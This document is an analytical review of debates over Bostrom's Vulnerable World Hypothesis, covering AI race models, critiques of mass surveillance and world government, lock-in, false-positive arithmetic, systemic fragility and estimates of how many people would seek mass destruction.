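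Other writers have studied the race without relying on the wider hypothesis. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the greatest risks come from a tight race. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead, to give them time for safety. The 2013 model partly supports this, since a leader with a larger margin can take more precautions. But if both sides seek a lead, the one behind will try to close the gap, and the lead may not last long enough to be useful.

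In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that supporters of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, underestimate the risks of racing, overestimate the private benefits of winning and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, such a race would not strictly be a Type-2a vulnerability, because the incentives to race would be weaker than the participants believed. It could be just as dangerous while the mistake lasted, but governments might be able to end it by understanding their own interests better.

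*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats this disagreement as a question of when rivals would race and when they would pause. It extends the work of Armstrong and colleagues with a model of two rivals, each with a threshold that depends on the gap in their capabilities. Pausing becomes a rival's best response when the risk of catastrophe exceeds its threshold. The model has four possible worlds. In "Safe Harmony", the risk exceeds both thresholds and both rivals pause out of self-interest. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is a race. In "Trust", coordination is the barrier to pausing. In "Subversion", the two rivals are in different strategic positions.

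The paper uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on large surveys of experts, who could be overestimating or underestimating the danger. Even if the estimate is wrong, the distinction between the worlds is useful because each calls for a different amount of global governance. Rivals in "Safe Harmony" need only recognize the danger, while those in "Trust" may need little more than a reliable way to check that the other side has paused. In "Preemption", reassurance would fail, and an agreement would have to change what each side gains by racing. Bostrom's call for governance strong enough to hold "even where there are very strong incentives to defect" addresses this last case.

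## Objections to mass surveillance and world government, 2018 to 2025

Bostrom wrote in the 2019 paper that he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of preventive policing and global governance, because these were already well known. He told readers not to take this as a sign that the objections were weak. Critics have since set out these objections at length. Most ask whether the two remedies would do more harm than the technology, and spend little time on whether a black ball exists.

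### Competition and the single point of failure

Economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) appeared about a week after the announcement of Bostrom's working paper. Hanson admired Bostrom's work but disputed his remark about the well-known downsides of stronger governance. He argued that if Bostrom could look into the far future for unfamiliar reasons to want more governance, somebody should also look there for unfamiliar reasons to want less. Hanson warned that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme and unlikely scenarios exist on both sides and nobody has a good way to weigh them against each other. He also thought that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to early fears about nanotechnology. He wanted people to improve the quality of governance first, so that they could have more of it with fewer of the drawbacks.

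The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *Vox* on 19 November 2018 that universal surveillance would not stop police from enforcing the law selectively or governments from criminalising legitimate conduct, and could easily make both problems worse. Police who see every minor offence cannot prosecute them all, and the more offences they see, the more freedom they have to single out people they dislike. Where a state has outlawed peaceful protest, perfect enforcement is worse than ordinary enforcement.

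Bostrom answers that the VWH supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. But the cameras in his High-tech Panopticon would record everything else too. A state that used the system only to prevent mass destruction would lose most of the savings on ordinary crime that he thinks could pay for it, so governments would have a financial reason to ignore the limit.

Piper also reported Hanson's concern that a world government would be a single point of failure and would end competition between political systems. Bostrom concedes this in the published paper. He writes that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow an experiment that showed a better way. He adds that such a government would be further from the people it ruled, which could make it less legitimate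 and more prone to bureaucratic decay.

According to Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance*, governments have usually faced competition at some larger scale, even where they faced none at home. A world government would have no such competition. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would also take away people's ability to "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country, and that in the worst case nobody could escape a global tyranny. The essay makes a general case and expresses doubt that the world's major problems require a world government, whereas Bostrom thinks a black ball might make one necessary.

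Competition between states protects civilization from mistakes that ruin only the state that makes them, but it increases the risk from mistakes that can devastate the whole world. Suppose, for illustration, that any government has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making a ruinous mistake. A single world government would then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without one. If there were ten independent states and each could ruin only itself, the others would almost always survive. But if each could devastate the whole world, the yearly risk would be about ten times as high, and the chance of lasting the thousand years would fall to 37 per cent. Hanson's objection therefore applies best to bad laws, bad economics and bad ideas, whose effects mostly stay within borders, and least to the weapons that concerned Bostrom.

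Bostrom's definition of global governance already allows a compromise, in which a world body has authority only over weapons of mass destruction and a few similar dangers. States would remain free to compete on taxes, schools and most other things. But the body would need the power to overrule any state on a matter of vital security, and it might use that power to extend its own authority.

A more competent world government would not necessarily be safer. Hanson had long worried that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one that pursues widely shared goals through futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to choose policies. Such a government might avoid collapse, but he concludes that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

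### The press and the missing "if"

On 17 April 2019 Bostrom discussed the paper on stage at the TED conference in Vancouver. When its host, Chris Anderson, asked him what the hypothesis was, Bostrom began by calling it an attempt to think about "a sort of structural feature of the current human condition", according to the transcript on Amara.

His case for surveillance is conditional. It applies only if a technology lets individuals cause mass destruction and nothing milder can stop them.

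News reports often omitted Bostrom's conditions. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in Oxford's student newspaper, reported that he had "argued in favour of mass surveillance". Futurism wrote that he believed mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to prevent a technology from destroying humanity. The headline of Business Insider's *An Oxford philosopher who's inspired Elon Musk thinks mass surveillance might be* (2019) was more careful, keeping the word "might". WIRED's *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019) introduced an interview with him by saying his "vision of a totalitarian future" showed that the cure might be worse than the cause.

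The Futurism article also includes a correction from Bostrom. He had told the TED audience that there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks to mass surveillance and global governance". He was only pointing out that these measures might be the one way to survive a black ball.

Some early readers had expected this before the TED appearance. In the comments under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post about the new paper, one reader suggested making the Panopticon section drier because the example was so vivid. Another shared the worry but was somewhat reassured by how little coverage there had been, and praised the *Financial Times* for a nuanced report.

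Bostrom hoped to add a new consideration to public debates about surveillance, so the headlines matter to the argument's practical effect, though they don't count against the argument itself. Once people forget that a reason applies only under extreme conditions, they can end up using it to support ordinary surveillance programmes.

### Is a hypothetical argument a recommendation?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp presented the VWH paper as an argument that the world needs extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing, and warned that an authoritarian state might take over such a system.

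Bostrom's defenders replied that this objection misdescribed him, since the paper offers only a reason that other considerations could outweigh. They added that its most severe passage, on states that refuse to monitor their citizens, applies only to a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

In reply, supporters of Cremer and Kemp's criticism pointed out that Bostrom had published the argument in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the start. He had also repeated it in the magazine *Aeon* and in popular interviews, where "turnkey totalitarianism" was a central theme. One critic thought that the community around Bostrom used philosophical papers to guide policy, then called them merely hypothetical when somebody objected. On this view, a paper meant for policymakers should have examined the history of totalitarian surveillance and warned much more strongly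 against misuse.

The defenders are right about what the paper claims. Cremer and Kemp leave out its conditions and Bostrom's refusal to give an overall verdict. But the paper isn't neutral. Bostrom writes that his argument should make people's view of stronger governance "more favourable than it otherwise would have been", and he closes by advising those with the power to bring it about to consider that fundamental changes in policing or global governance "may be the only way" to protect civilization in general. A reader who already favours surveillance could reasonably find this encouraging.

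### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom admits that a surveillance system kept on standby for emergencies would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete system of control that a later ruler would only need to switch on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home. For many years, officials obey the law and switch them on only with a warrant. But the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and the first government that wanted to misuse them, out of malice, panic or overconfidence, could do so.

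Mass surveillance might do some harm even without a tyrant. Bostrom suggests that people who believe everything they do is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and might avoid saying anything that could provoke an outrage mob or spoil a job application. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. He doesn't estimate how strong these effects would be.

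He offers three replies. The first is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that a particular decision requires. Some of the tools exist. For example, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way for police to find which phones were near every one of a series of crimes. It compares encrypted lists of the phones near each crime and reveals only the numbers that appear on all of them.

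Shared control can make a system less reliable in an emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that five people must approve each use of the system, and that a corrupt government has an independent 10 per cent chance of winning over each of them. Its chance of winning over all five is only 1 in 100,000. But if each person also has an independent 5 per cent chance of being out of reach or wrongly refusing in a real emergency, all five will approve in time only 77 per cent of the time, far short of the near-perfect reliability that Bostrom wants. The protection against abuse also disappears if one government can appoint all five.

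Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work in practice. In a note he lists ways they could fail. People might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover its flaws only after years of normal use. Even a system that worked perfectly might lead other states to copy it without the safeguards.

His second reply is that a careful project begun "at a time of comparative calm" might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis. This could be true. If, for example, there were a 40 per cent chance that a future crisis would lead frightened governments to build a surveillance system in a hurry, and half of such systems ended in tyranny, doing nothing would carry a 20 per cent risk of tyranny, and a careful project with a 10 per cent risk would halve it.

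That comparison assumes that the calm project's safeguards survive the crisis. If the crisis still has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and a frightened government would then have a 30 per cent chance of overriding the safeguards, the calm project's total risk rises to about 21 per cent. Nearly all of the project's advantage depends on how the system would perform under the kind of government Sanchez had in mind. Bostrom's reply shows that building early isn't necessarily more dangerous, but he gives no reason to think it would usually be safer.

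His third reply is that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Whether it is depends on how likely those vulnerabilities are and how bad the totalitarianism would be. In 2022, two essays challenged him on how bad it would be.

### The state as a source of catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, asked whether a world surveillance state would reduce existential risk at all, setting aside the objection that life under one would be unpleasant. He compared such a state to a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

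Such a state would have to stay in power to protect humanity, so whatever its aims, it would have reasons to crush dissent and blame scapegoats for its failures. It might also prevent harmless innovation, because new industries create new elites who demand political influence, as merchants and industrialists once did from Europe's landowners. The result could be permanent technological stagnation, which Bostrom himself classes as an existential catastrophe.

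The state would also need some of the most dangerous technologies, perhaps including the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom says a global institution might keep. The Panopticon would require an AI that monitored nearly everything people did and could help direct armed officers. Tabarrok found it astonishing that someone worried about AI would even mention this as a protection.

Tabarrok's best argument is that the power to solve a problem doesn't produce the will to solve it. He is responding to Bostrom's claim that effective global governance would make "safe first strike" trivial to solve. Many governments could tax pollution within their own borders, yet they spend billions subsidizing fossil fuels and cars because well-organized groups benefit. A world government could spread the costs of such favours over even more people, and each voter would have even less influence.

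Tabarrok argues from history that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. He cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's, and the Soviet Union and Communist China, to which he attributes perhaps 100 million deaths together. Historians dispute that total, which would be about 4 per cent of the world's population in 1950, spread over several decades. Tabarrok acknowledges that none of his cases reaches the 15 per cent threshold. They are strong evidence that states can kill on an enormous scale, and that wars between states are only part of the problem. But we can't estimate from them how often a world government would do so, since there has never been one.

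Tabarrok sometimes makes Bostrom's position sound harsher than it is. He quotes the sentence about states that fail to monitor their citizens but stops before the parenthesis that allows for other mechanisms. He also writes that any sign of dangerous research would bring armed police to imprison or kill the researcher, whereas an officer in Bostrom's illustration may first ask the monitored person for an explanation. These errors don't affect the argument about motives. Bostrom accepts in a note that either remedy could in theory make civilization more vulnerable.

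As an alternative, Tabarrok proposes faster and broader technological progress, assuming that every black ball has an antidote. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, both arrive together 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that the black ball comes first falls only slightly, to about 45 per cent. Faster progress also shortens the wait for an antidote that comes second. But the model fails if some black balls have no antidote, or if a defence takes much longer to deploy than a weapon.

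He doesn't oppose all oversight, and thinks moderate international policing of nuclear, biological and AI technology might well reduce risk. Bostrom also suggests beginning with limited measures of this kind, but the two disagree about whether such measures could ever be enough.

### Surveillance at its best

The second essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, appeared within weeks of Tabarrok's. It argues that a surveillance system would have serious drawbacks even in the best case, in which good people run it, it works extremely well, everyone has agreed to it democratically, and it covers the whole world.

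The essay takes the main harm of surveillance from the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need privacy to develop new ideas, which often begin as half-formed challenges to accepted opinion. People who know they are being watched are drawn towards "the mainstream and the boring". Secret surveillance wouldn't solve this, because it probably couldn't stay secret and could be used for blackmail. Trust might also lose some of its value if nobody had to earn it, but Bostrom thinks less crime might create more trust. Neither he nor the essay provides measurements that would settle the matter.

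Readers answered that people adapt. Britons now accept street cameras that would have alarmed them if they had all appeared at once, and somebody who grew up under complete surveillance might find it normal. This is plausible, but adaptation isn't necessarily harmless, since people can get used to surveillance by learning what not to say. The essay also suggested that the harm may not rise steadily with the number of cameras. Many of the worst effects might appear only when people can't go anywhere unobserved, in which case we can infer little about the Panopticon from the acceptance of street cameras.

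The essay then removes the favourable assumptions. If good people aren't in charge, malicious people will try to join or capture the surveillance system for their own use. Replacing human officers with software reduces that danger, but attackers have often fooled image-recognition systems. If the surveillance is less effective than people think, they may neglect other defences, such as preparing for a pandemic. If it isn't global, attackers can move to a country without it.

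Democratic consent to mass surveillance may be the hardest requirement to meet. Each person would give up a lot of privacy for a small reduction in their own chance of dying in a catastrophe, since most of the benefit would go to other people and later generations. Once the cameras were in place, a government could easily use them against lesser offences.

One commenter objected that a false sense of security is less likely than the essay supposes, since wearing seat belts probably doesn't make people drive more recklessly. The commenter added that even a fairly ineffective system might frighten some plotters into giving up and make it harder for the others to recruit. The author accepted this but expected plotters to discover the system's weaknesses over time. Imperfect surveillance may therefore still be useful, but a system that deters many attackers would fail against a weapon that only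 one attacker needs to use.

### Lock-in

Both essays treat permanent tyranny as the greatest danger. A regime is locked in when it is so secure that nothing is likely to remove it. Past tyrannies have ended through revolts, foreign defeat, the death of a ruler or comparison with more successful neighbours. Global surveillance would make revolt extremely difficult, and a world government would have no foreign enemies or neighbours. The forum post *Singleton* agrees that a single world government would help against nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technologies, but calls a stable world tyranny supported by mass surveillance "itself an existential risk".

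Even if surveillance made tyranny no more likely, it could do great harm by making tyranny last longer. For example, a regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year lasts 50 years on average. If surveillance cut that chance to 0.02 per cent, the average would be 5,000 years.

Lock-in is an especially serious objection to the VWH because Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover within a century or two. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might prefer a substantial risk of such a disaster to a smaller risk of permanent tyranny. If the x-VWH is true, however, the disaster would also be permanent, and the comparison is much closer.

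A reader of the second essay replied that permanent catastrophes are not all equally bad, and that life in the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might be better than extinction, or than a future in which AI tortured people forever. For example, surveillance that lowers the chance of extinction by 6 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 10 is narrowly worthwhile if the tyranny is half as bad as extinction, but not if it is 70 per cent as bad. Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these numbers. The author conceded that surveillance might sometimes be worth its risks in principle, but doubted that anyone could make those risks small enough.

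### Security in the name of humanity

In 2020 Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, proposed a policy of "existential security", meaning the protection of humankind, alongside the existing ideas of national and human security. He drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders describe something as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Sears largely favoured describing existential risks this way, because it might give them the urgency they deserve.

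Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed his attempt to connect the two fields but worried about where it could lead. They called the VWH the most dramatic example so far of an "uncritical embrace of security logics", one that ends in planetary surveillance and "pre-emptive global micro-policing".

They had three main concerns. The first was that whoever acts in the name of humanity must decide what humanity is and what it needs, and powerful states have a long record of presenting their own interests as everyone's. The second was that the modern idea of security grew up around the sovereign state, particularly in the United States from about 1940, so applying it to the whole planet could bring in the idea of a world state without anyone having argued for one. The third was that a threat is direct and close at hand, while a risk is only a possibility of future harm. Emergency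 powers against a threat can lapse when the threat has gone, but powers against risks may not, because there are always more possible harms to guard against.

Hobson and Corry are unfair to call Bostrom "uncritical", since he describes many of the dangers himself. They also repeat the mistake in *Democratising Risk* by saying that he advocates exceptional measures. But they do identify a gap in his argument with their point about risks and threats. The VWH gives no date for drawing a black ball, and the urn may still contain one after any number of safe inventions. A standby surveillance system would therefore never clearly have served its purpose, and Bostrom proposes no rule for ending it.

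Hobson and Corry's concern about powerful states also applies to Bostrom's remark that one dominant superpower would be enough. But they don't offer another way to stop a pathogen that one person could release. Their argument is a good reason to ask who would control the remedy and when it would end, but it can't show that the world could do without one.

### When repression creates enemies

These objections all concern harm that surveillance might do even while succeeding at its official task. The philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that it might also fail at that task, by enlarging the apocalyptic residual. He called this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees her father beaten to death during China's Cultural Revolution, is persecuted herself, and later invites an alien civilization to Earth because she has lost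 all faith in humanity.

If Ćirković is right, the size of the apocalyptic residual depends partly on how governments treat people. Expanding surveillance and policing could radicalize some people, even if governments mean well. He therefore wants preventing totalitarianism to be a high priority, both to protect people's rights and to reduce the number who want to destroy the world. He also recommends an effort to map possible technologies.

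Suppose that the police stop a fraction *f* of attackers, but repression multiplies the number of would-be attackers by *m*. The number who get through changes by a factor of *m* × (1 − *f*), so policing makes things worse when *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *f*). If the police stop half of all attackers, repression does more harm than good once it more than doubles the number of would-be attackers. If they stop 99 per cent, that number would have to grow more than a hundredfold.

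The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore most damaging to a harsh but inefficient police state. It still matters to an efficient one if a single attack could cause catastrophe. If there are 8,000 would-be attackers and police stop all but one in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. If repression triples the number of attackers, the chance rises to about 21 per cent.

A novel is not evidence, and the size of *m* is unknown. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. If his uncertainty about how many attackers a weapon would require extends equally to larger numbers, doubling the residual would add only a similar amount. Ćirković's effect is therefore a real drawback of repression, but probably not enough by itself to outweigh the case for preventive policing.

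### Eight thousand plotters

Even a government with no wish to oppress anyone would have to decide whom to stop. Bostrom predicts that a frightened public would accept a hundred innocent people in prison for every genuine plotter. He does not propose this ratio, but it can be used to work out how accurate a surveillance system would have to be.

As an illustration, this calculation again assumes 8,000 plotters, or one for every million people in a world of 8 billion. At Bostrom's ratio, the authorities would wrongly imprison 800,000 people. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly pick out only about one in 10,000 of the almost 8 billion innocent people, or 0.01 per cent. The table gives the results for other error rates if the system catches every plotter.

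| Share of innocent people the system wrongly picks out | Innocent people in prison | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

A system that is right about 99 per cent of innocent people would still imprison 80 million of them worldwide. Plotters are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the system imprisoned a hundred innocent people for each plotter, a prisoner would have a 1 in 101 chance of being a plotter, just under the 1 per cent threshold that he mentions for preventive imprisonment.

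The error rate must also cover the whole period of surveillance. If the system judges everyone afresh each week and its errors are independent, it could wrongly imprison only about one in every 520,000 innocent people a week without exceeding 800,000 wrongful imprisonments a year.

A second check could help. Two independent tests that each flag 1 per cent of innocent people would both flag only 0.01 per cent of them. But if each test flags 99 per cent of plotters, both would flag only 98 per cent of them, and about 160 would remain free. The tests probably wouldn't be independent, since a person whose hobby looks suspicious to the software may look suspicious to an officer too.

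With "easy nukes", 160 plotters left free could ruin 160 cities. If a pathogen needed only one release, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 76,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching them all. Making it that sensitive would almost certainly cause more false alarms. A government would therefore have to imprison the largest number of innocent people to guard against the weapons that best justify preventive policing.

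The harm to innocent people depends on what happens to those the system picks out. In a note, Bostrom mentions a milder policy that would only bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials needed for an attack. Barring 800,000 innocent people from biology laboratories would be unjust and might end some careers, but it would be far less terrible than imprisoning them. The policy works only if the weapon requires something that a government can keep from suspects. If the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery, the government would have to watch or confine people instead.

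## The dispute over whether the world is vulnerable, 2020 to 2026

Most critics of surveillance and world government left open whether the VWH is true, as Bostrom did. Their case would be stronger in a world without black balls, because these measures would carry all the same dangers but provide much less protection.

### What could count as evidence

Nielsen points out that the VWH is not an ordinary empirical claim, because it covers every technology anyone could ever invent, far more than people can examine. If somebody invented a cheap device that quickly killed everyone, this would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, his alternative to the VWH, but it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks growing knowledge can raise or lower the plausibility of the VWH. Fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics would have been hard to predict before anyone understood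 how they work, and he takes this as a reason for caution.

Nielsen calls the friendly version a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and describes a continuum of positions between the two. Both can be true because Nielsen has a worse disaster in mind, the end of civilization, whereas Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. For example, both would be true if some future technology were almost certain to kill two billion people but none would ever kill everyone.

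For most of his life, Nielsen assumed that the world was friendly. He thought scientists should pursue basic research aggressively and governments should ban only obvious harms, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts that this policy can last forever. He expected people to divide over whether cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" are possible. He also found a third group who would rather not discuss the question, and he thinks they are in effect assuming the world is friendly without defending that view.

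He suspects that people's opinions depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists have different intuitions about what can go wrong. If he is right, a survey of experts would be poor evidence, because the result would depend on which experts took part.

The most direct test would be to look for a recipe for ruin, which Nielsen admits he finds tempting as a scientific puzzle. He thinks scientists should resist, because knowing that such a recipe exists may be most of what someone needs to find it.

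Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a less direct test. Bostrom attributes humanity's avoidance of a black ball so far to luck, but Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that the urn model treats invention as essentially random. He argues that because technologies build on one another, researchers could map their connections and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. The analogy is limited because mechanics have seen thousands of cars break down, while nobody has seen a black ball. A map good enough to settle whether the world is vulnerable would also be useful to an attacker.

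### A planet of magnesium sand

Even experts can miss a danger that is already within reach. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the US president's chief military adviser in 1945, who predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, but the bomb depended on physics outside his experience.

Nielsen adds that the energy in a nuclear bomb is surprisingly cheap. One kilotonne of explosive energy equals roughly $50,000 of wholesale electricity, and he estimates that an American B83 hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The main obstacle for private groups that want to build a bomb is getting the nuclear material. There is no general reason why every very destructive process should need an ingredient so hard to obtain.

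His best illustration is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. A thin layer of magnesium oxide protects each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have probably never seen one. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could ignite the grains. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so the fire would spread wherever there was sand.

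A warning about this would sound absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone could start the fire. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, and the planet would also need an unusually quiet past, because a natural spark in a pocket of oxygen could have burned the sand before anyone evolved. The example is good evidence that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but it doesn't show how common such worlds are or whether the Earth is one.

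The danger would also depend on the planet's other technologies. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes. Nielsen therefore thinks the VWH is about whether civilization must pass through a whole set of technologies and institutions (a "technium") in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. Accidents of history also matter. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people can already make.

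The urn metaphor gives each ball a fixed colour, which is a serious problem because one technology can change how dangerous another is. An early reader of Bostrom's working paper suggested that drawing some white balls should lighten the dark ones still in the urn, as a century of medical advances has done for the risk of a man-made pandemic. New technologies can also darken other balls, since a harmless laboratory technique may become dangerous once cheap machines can carry it out.

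### What survival can prove

A more hopeful argument is that people would not still be here if the world were easy to destroy. People have used this argument to dismiss Ice-9, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The Earth's water has had billions of years to form it by chance and has not done so.

The argument works well for events that also happen in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, and the Moon has survived. But as Nielsen explains, the argument is much weaker for something that an intelligent search might find but chance would almost never produce.

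A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a destructive recipe has 20 steps with 100 options at each step, giving 10⁴⁰ possible recipes. A billion random attempts every second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in 70 trillion of them. Scientists who understood the process well enough to test each step separately would need at most 2,000 tests. Real problems are seldom this easy to divide, but much of science consists of finding ways to divide them.

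Humanity's survival so far is also biased evidence about whether the world is vulnerable, because no one would be left to observe an extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman note in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that this makes direct evidence of successful attacks on humanity impossible.

How much the bias matters depends on what differs between civilizations. If 1,000 civilizations can easily destroy themselves and 1 per cent of them survive, while another 1,000 cannot and all survive, a survivor chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of being from the safe group. Survival is then strong evidence of safety. But if the danger comes from the laws of physics, every civilization faces the same danger, and all survivors would see a history without self-destruction whether those laws made it easy or hard. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should still consider the safer laws more likely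 because more observers would exist under them.

This difficulty mainly affects the x-VWH, the variant about existential catastrophe. A disaster that just met Bostrom's lower threshold would leave billions of people alive to remember it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence about the technologies people already have, though not very strong evidence. If the chance of devastation had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, civilization would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without it.

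### Collapse without a black ball

Civilization might also become vulnerable through inventions that all seem safe. Manheim drafted this idea in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), within six weeks of the announcement of Bostrom's working paper. The published version, *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

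Farming is his main example. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. Many farms use the same services, so those farms can all fail together.

If a system needs all *N* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the parts. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with 10 parts fails about 10 per cent of the time, and one with 100 parts fails 63 per cent.

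Giving each of the 100 parts an equally reliable, independent backup cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. But if one failure in ten also disables the backup, the risk is about 10 per cent. Carmakers discovered a shared weakness of this kind after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when they learned that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

Manheim thinks companies will usually spend too little on resilience because a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may harm many others. Partial precautions may make the eventual collapse worse. If failures become rare but don't stop, people have time to build larger systems on top of a hidden weakness, and by the time the weakness appears, they may have thrown away the older equipment and forgotten how to use it. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, similarly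 argues that the process that creates fragility also hides it. He is hopeful that researchers can develop tools to detect fragility, but doubts that public debate is sophisticated enough to act on what they find.

Manheim says that his hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. The second is that economic growth does not make resources so plentiful that resilience is easy to maintain. The third is that some weaknesses remain hard to find. He adds that a global collapse also requires that people cannot return to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up, and that failures spread or share a cause.

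Manheim's examples support the claim that hidden dependence is common, but they are much weaker evidence that collapse is inevitable, because carmakers can survive a shortage of paint. Engineers can also design complex systems to tolerate failures, as they have with computer networks, although Manheim replies that such designs protect mainly against the faults their designers expected. To meet Bostrom's economic threshold, a breakdown would have to halve world output for over a decade, which would happen only if the world couldn't repair the damage sooner.

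Manheim treats a fragile world as a kind of vulnerable world, but it does not fit neatly into Bostrom's four types. It resembles Type-2b because many people each add a little to the problem, and Type-0 when nobody has noticed the weakness. Bostrom and Manheim both think that global governance and some restrictions on technology could help. They differ over preventive policing, Bostrom's other remedy, because it cannot stop a collapse that nobody is trying to cause. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much either. Manheim instead wants more research on resilient technologies and a search for weaknesses in existing systems. Much of this would be worthwhile even if he is wrong about inevitable collapse, and it needs no surveillance of individuals.

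### How many people would do it?

A Type-1 vulnerability requires people willing to cause destruction. Bostrom puts this group, the "apocalyptic residual", at more than one person in a million, which implies over 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom's two examples, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, had quite different aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect must bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win election to Japan's parliament, the sect turned to violence and looked for a device that could cause earthquakes. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

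Al-Qaeda had political goals it could not achieve if everyone died. *Who shapes global risk?* describes a 2018 framework by the philosopher Émile Torres that excludes most conventional terrorists from the group who would kill everyone. Rebels who want to free their country, for example, have no reason to kill the people in it. The size of the residual therefore depends on the weapon. Al-Qaeda might belong to the residual in "easy nukes", where an attacker can choose one city, but probably not in "moderately easy bio-doom", where a single release could also kill most of its supporters.

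Some people want humanity to end, or at least claim to. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists religious fanatics who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, environmental extremists, and individuals who want to kill as many people as possible before they die. It also lists people who take negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, to the extreme of wanting a world without people because it would contain no human suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman have not found any violent group that explicitly adopted this view. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity, but a handful is far fewer than 8,000.

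Terrorism statistics provide a rough check on Bostrom's figure. The Global Terrorism Database implies that between 2010 and 2019 there was, on average, about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every three million in a group of mostly rich Western countries. Most of these attacks killed nobody, and very few could have been attempts to destroy civilization. If one person in a million tried to destroy civilization each year, there would be almost as many such people as there are terrorist attacks of every kind.

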